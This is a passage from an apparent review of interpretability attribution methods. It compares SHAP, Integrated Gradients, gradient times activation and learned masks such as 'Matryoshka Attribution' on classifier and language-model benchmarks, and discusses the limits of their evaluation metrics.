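| Classifier | Scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
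|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | classifier weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

SHAP and Integrated Gradients modestly predicted which features had large effects, but not the direction of those effects. The linear classifier's weights predicted the direction of the effects but not which ones were large.

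Averaging over examples may explain part of this. For the linear classifier, SHAP multiplies a feature's weight by the difference between its activity and its average activity in a reference sample. These differences nearly cancel when averaged over many similar texts, so the sign of the average depends largely on chance. A separate test switched off active features in 100 sentences. For the linear classifier, the correlation between scores and the direction of the effect was 0.14 when scores were computed for the individual sentence and −0.31 when they were averaged. Averaged scores did at least as well as individual scores on the size of the effect.

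The methods also did poorly when evidence was removed. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence, the scores distinguished the changed features from the others with an accuracy measure of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentiment word, the measure was 0.52.

The SHAP scores explained classifiers that Xie and Al-Moubayed had trained on the features, but the interventions changed the language model, which may use the same features differently. These results therefore don't show that SHAP described the classifiers badly.

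### Gradient scores against learned masks

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, scored the parts of a model by learning a mask. Each training step has four parts:

1. Choose at random how many components, k, to keep.
2. Turn the current scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that sum to k.
3. Mix each component's activity with its activity on a contrasting prompt, according to its mask value.
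4. Adjust the scores so that the model favours its original answer more strongly.

Before learning starts, all the scores are equal, so every component gets the same mask value. This puts the model on a straight line between the contrasting prompt and the original one, and each random choice of k picks a point on that line. Averaged over these choices, the first update is a version of Integrated Gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the line and subtracts a common average from all the scores. Later updates differ from Integrated Gradients because the mask values are no longer all equal.

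The table shows results on a benchmark of 12 task-model pairs, with models including GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. The tester keeps only the top-scored attention heads and other large components, then measures how strongly the model still prefers the original answer. A value of 1 means it prefers that answer as strongly as the intact model does. The score is the area under the curve of this preference as the tester keeps more components. Keeping components in random order scores about 0.25.

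| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.46 |
| Integrated Gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| Matryoshka Attribution without learning | 1.33 |
| Differentiable binary masking, another learned mask | 1.48 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 |

Without learning, Matryoshka Attribution did about as well as Integrated Gradients, so nearly all of its advantage came from the later updates. Matryoshka Attribution used 500 backward passes per task, while ten-step Integrated Gradients used between 1,000 and 10,000.

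However, a score of 2.06 means that the kept components often produced a far stronger preference for the answer than the intact model did. A method can achieve this by keeping the components that support the answer and dropping those that oppose it. The measure therefore does not show how accurately the importance scores describe the intact model. The training also maximised the same preference that the test measures.

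Arora and colleagues recognise the first problem and add a second measure, which tests only whether a small set of components still gives the original answer. For the large components, Matryoshka Attribution and ten-step Integrated Gradients scored almost the same, at 0.48 and 0.47. For the connections between components, Integrated Gradients did better, averaging 0.94 against 0.83. Choosing small values of k more often during training raised the learned mask's score to 0.92.

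The two papers that scored internal components also report conflicting results for gradient times activation, known in this area as attribution patching. In the table above, it was only slightly better than a random order. But when Jantsch and colleagues used it to rank individual neurons and attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it scored 81.4 on factual statements, compared with 27.3 for the plain gradient and 7.8 for a random order. They set removed components to zero, while Arora and colleagues used activity from a contrasting prompt and scored larger components. Either difference could have changed the result.
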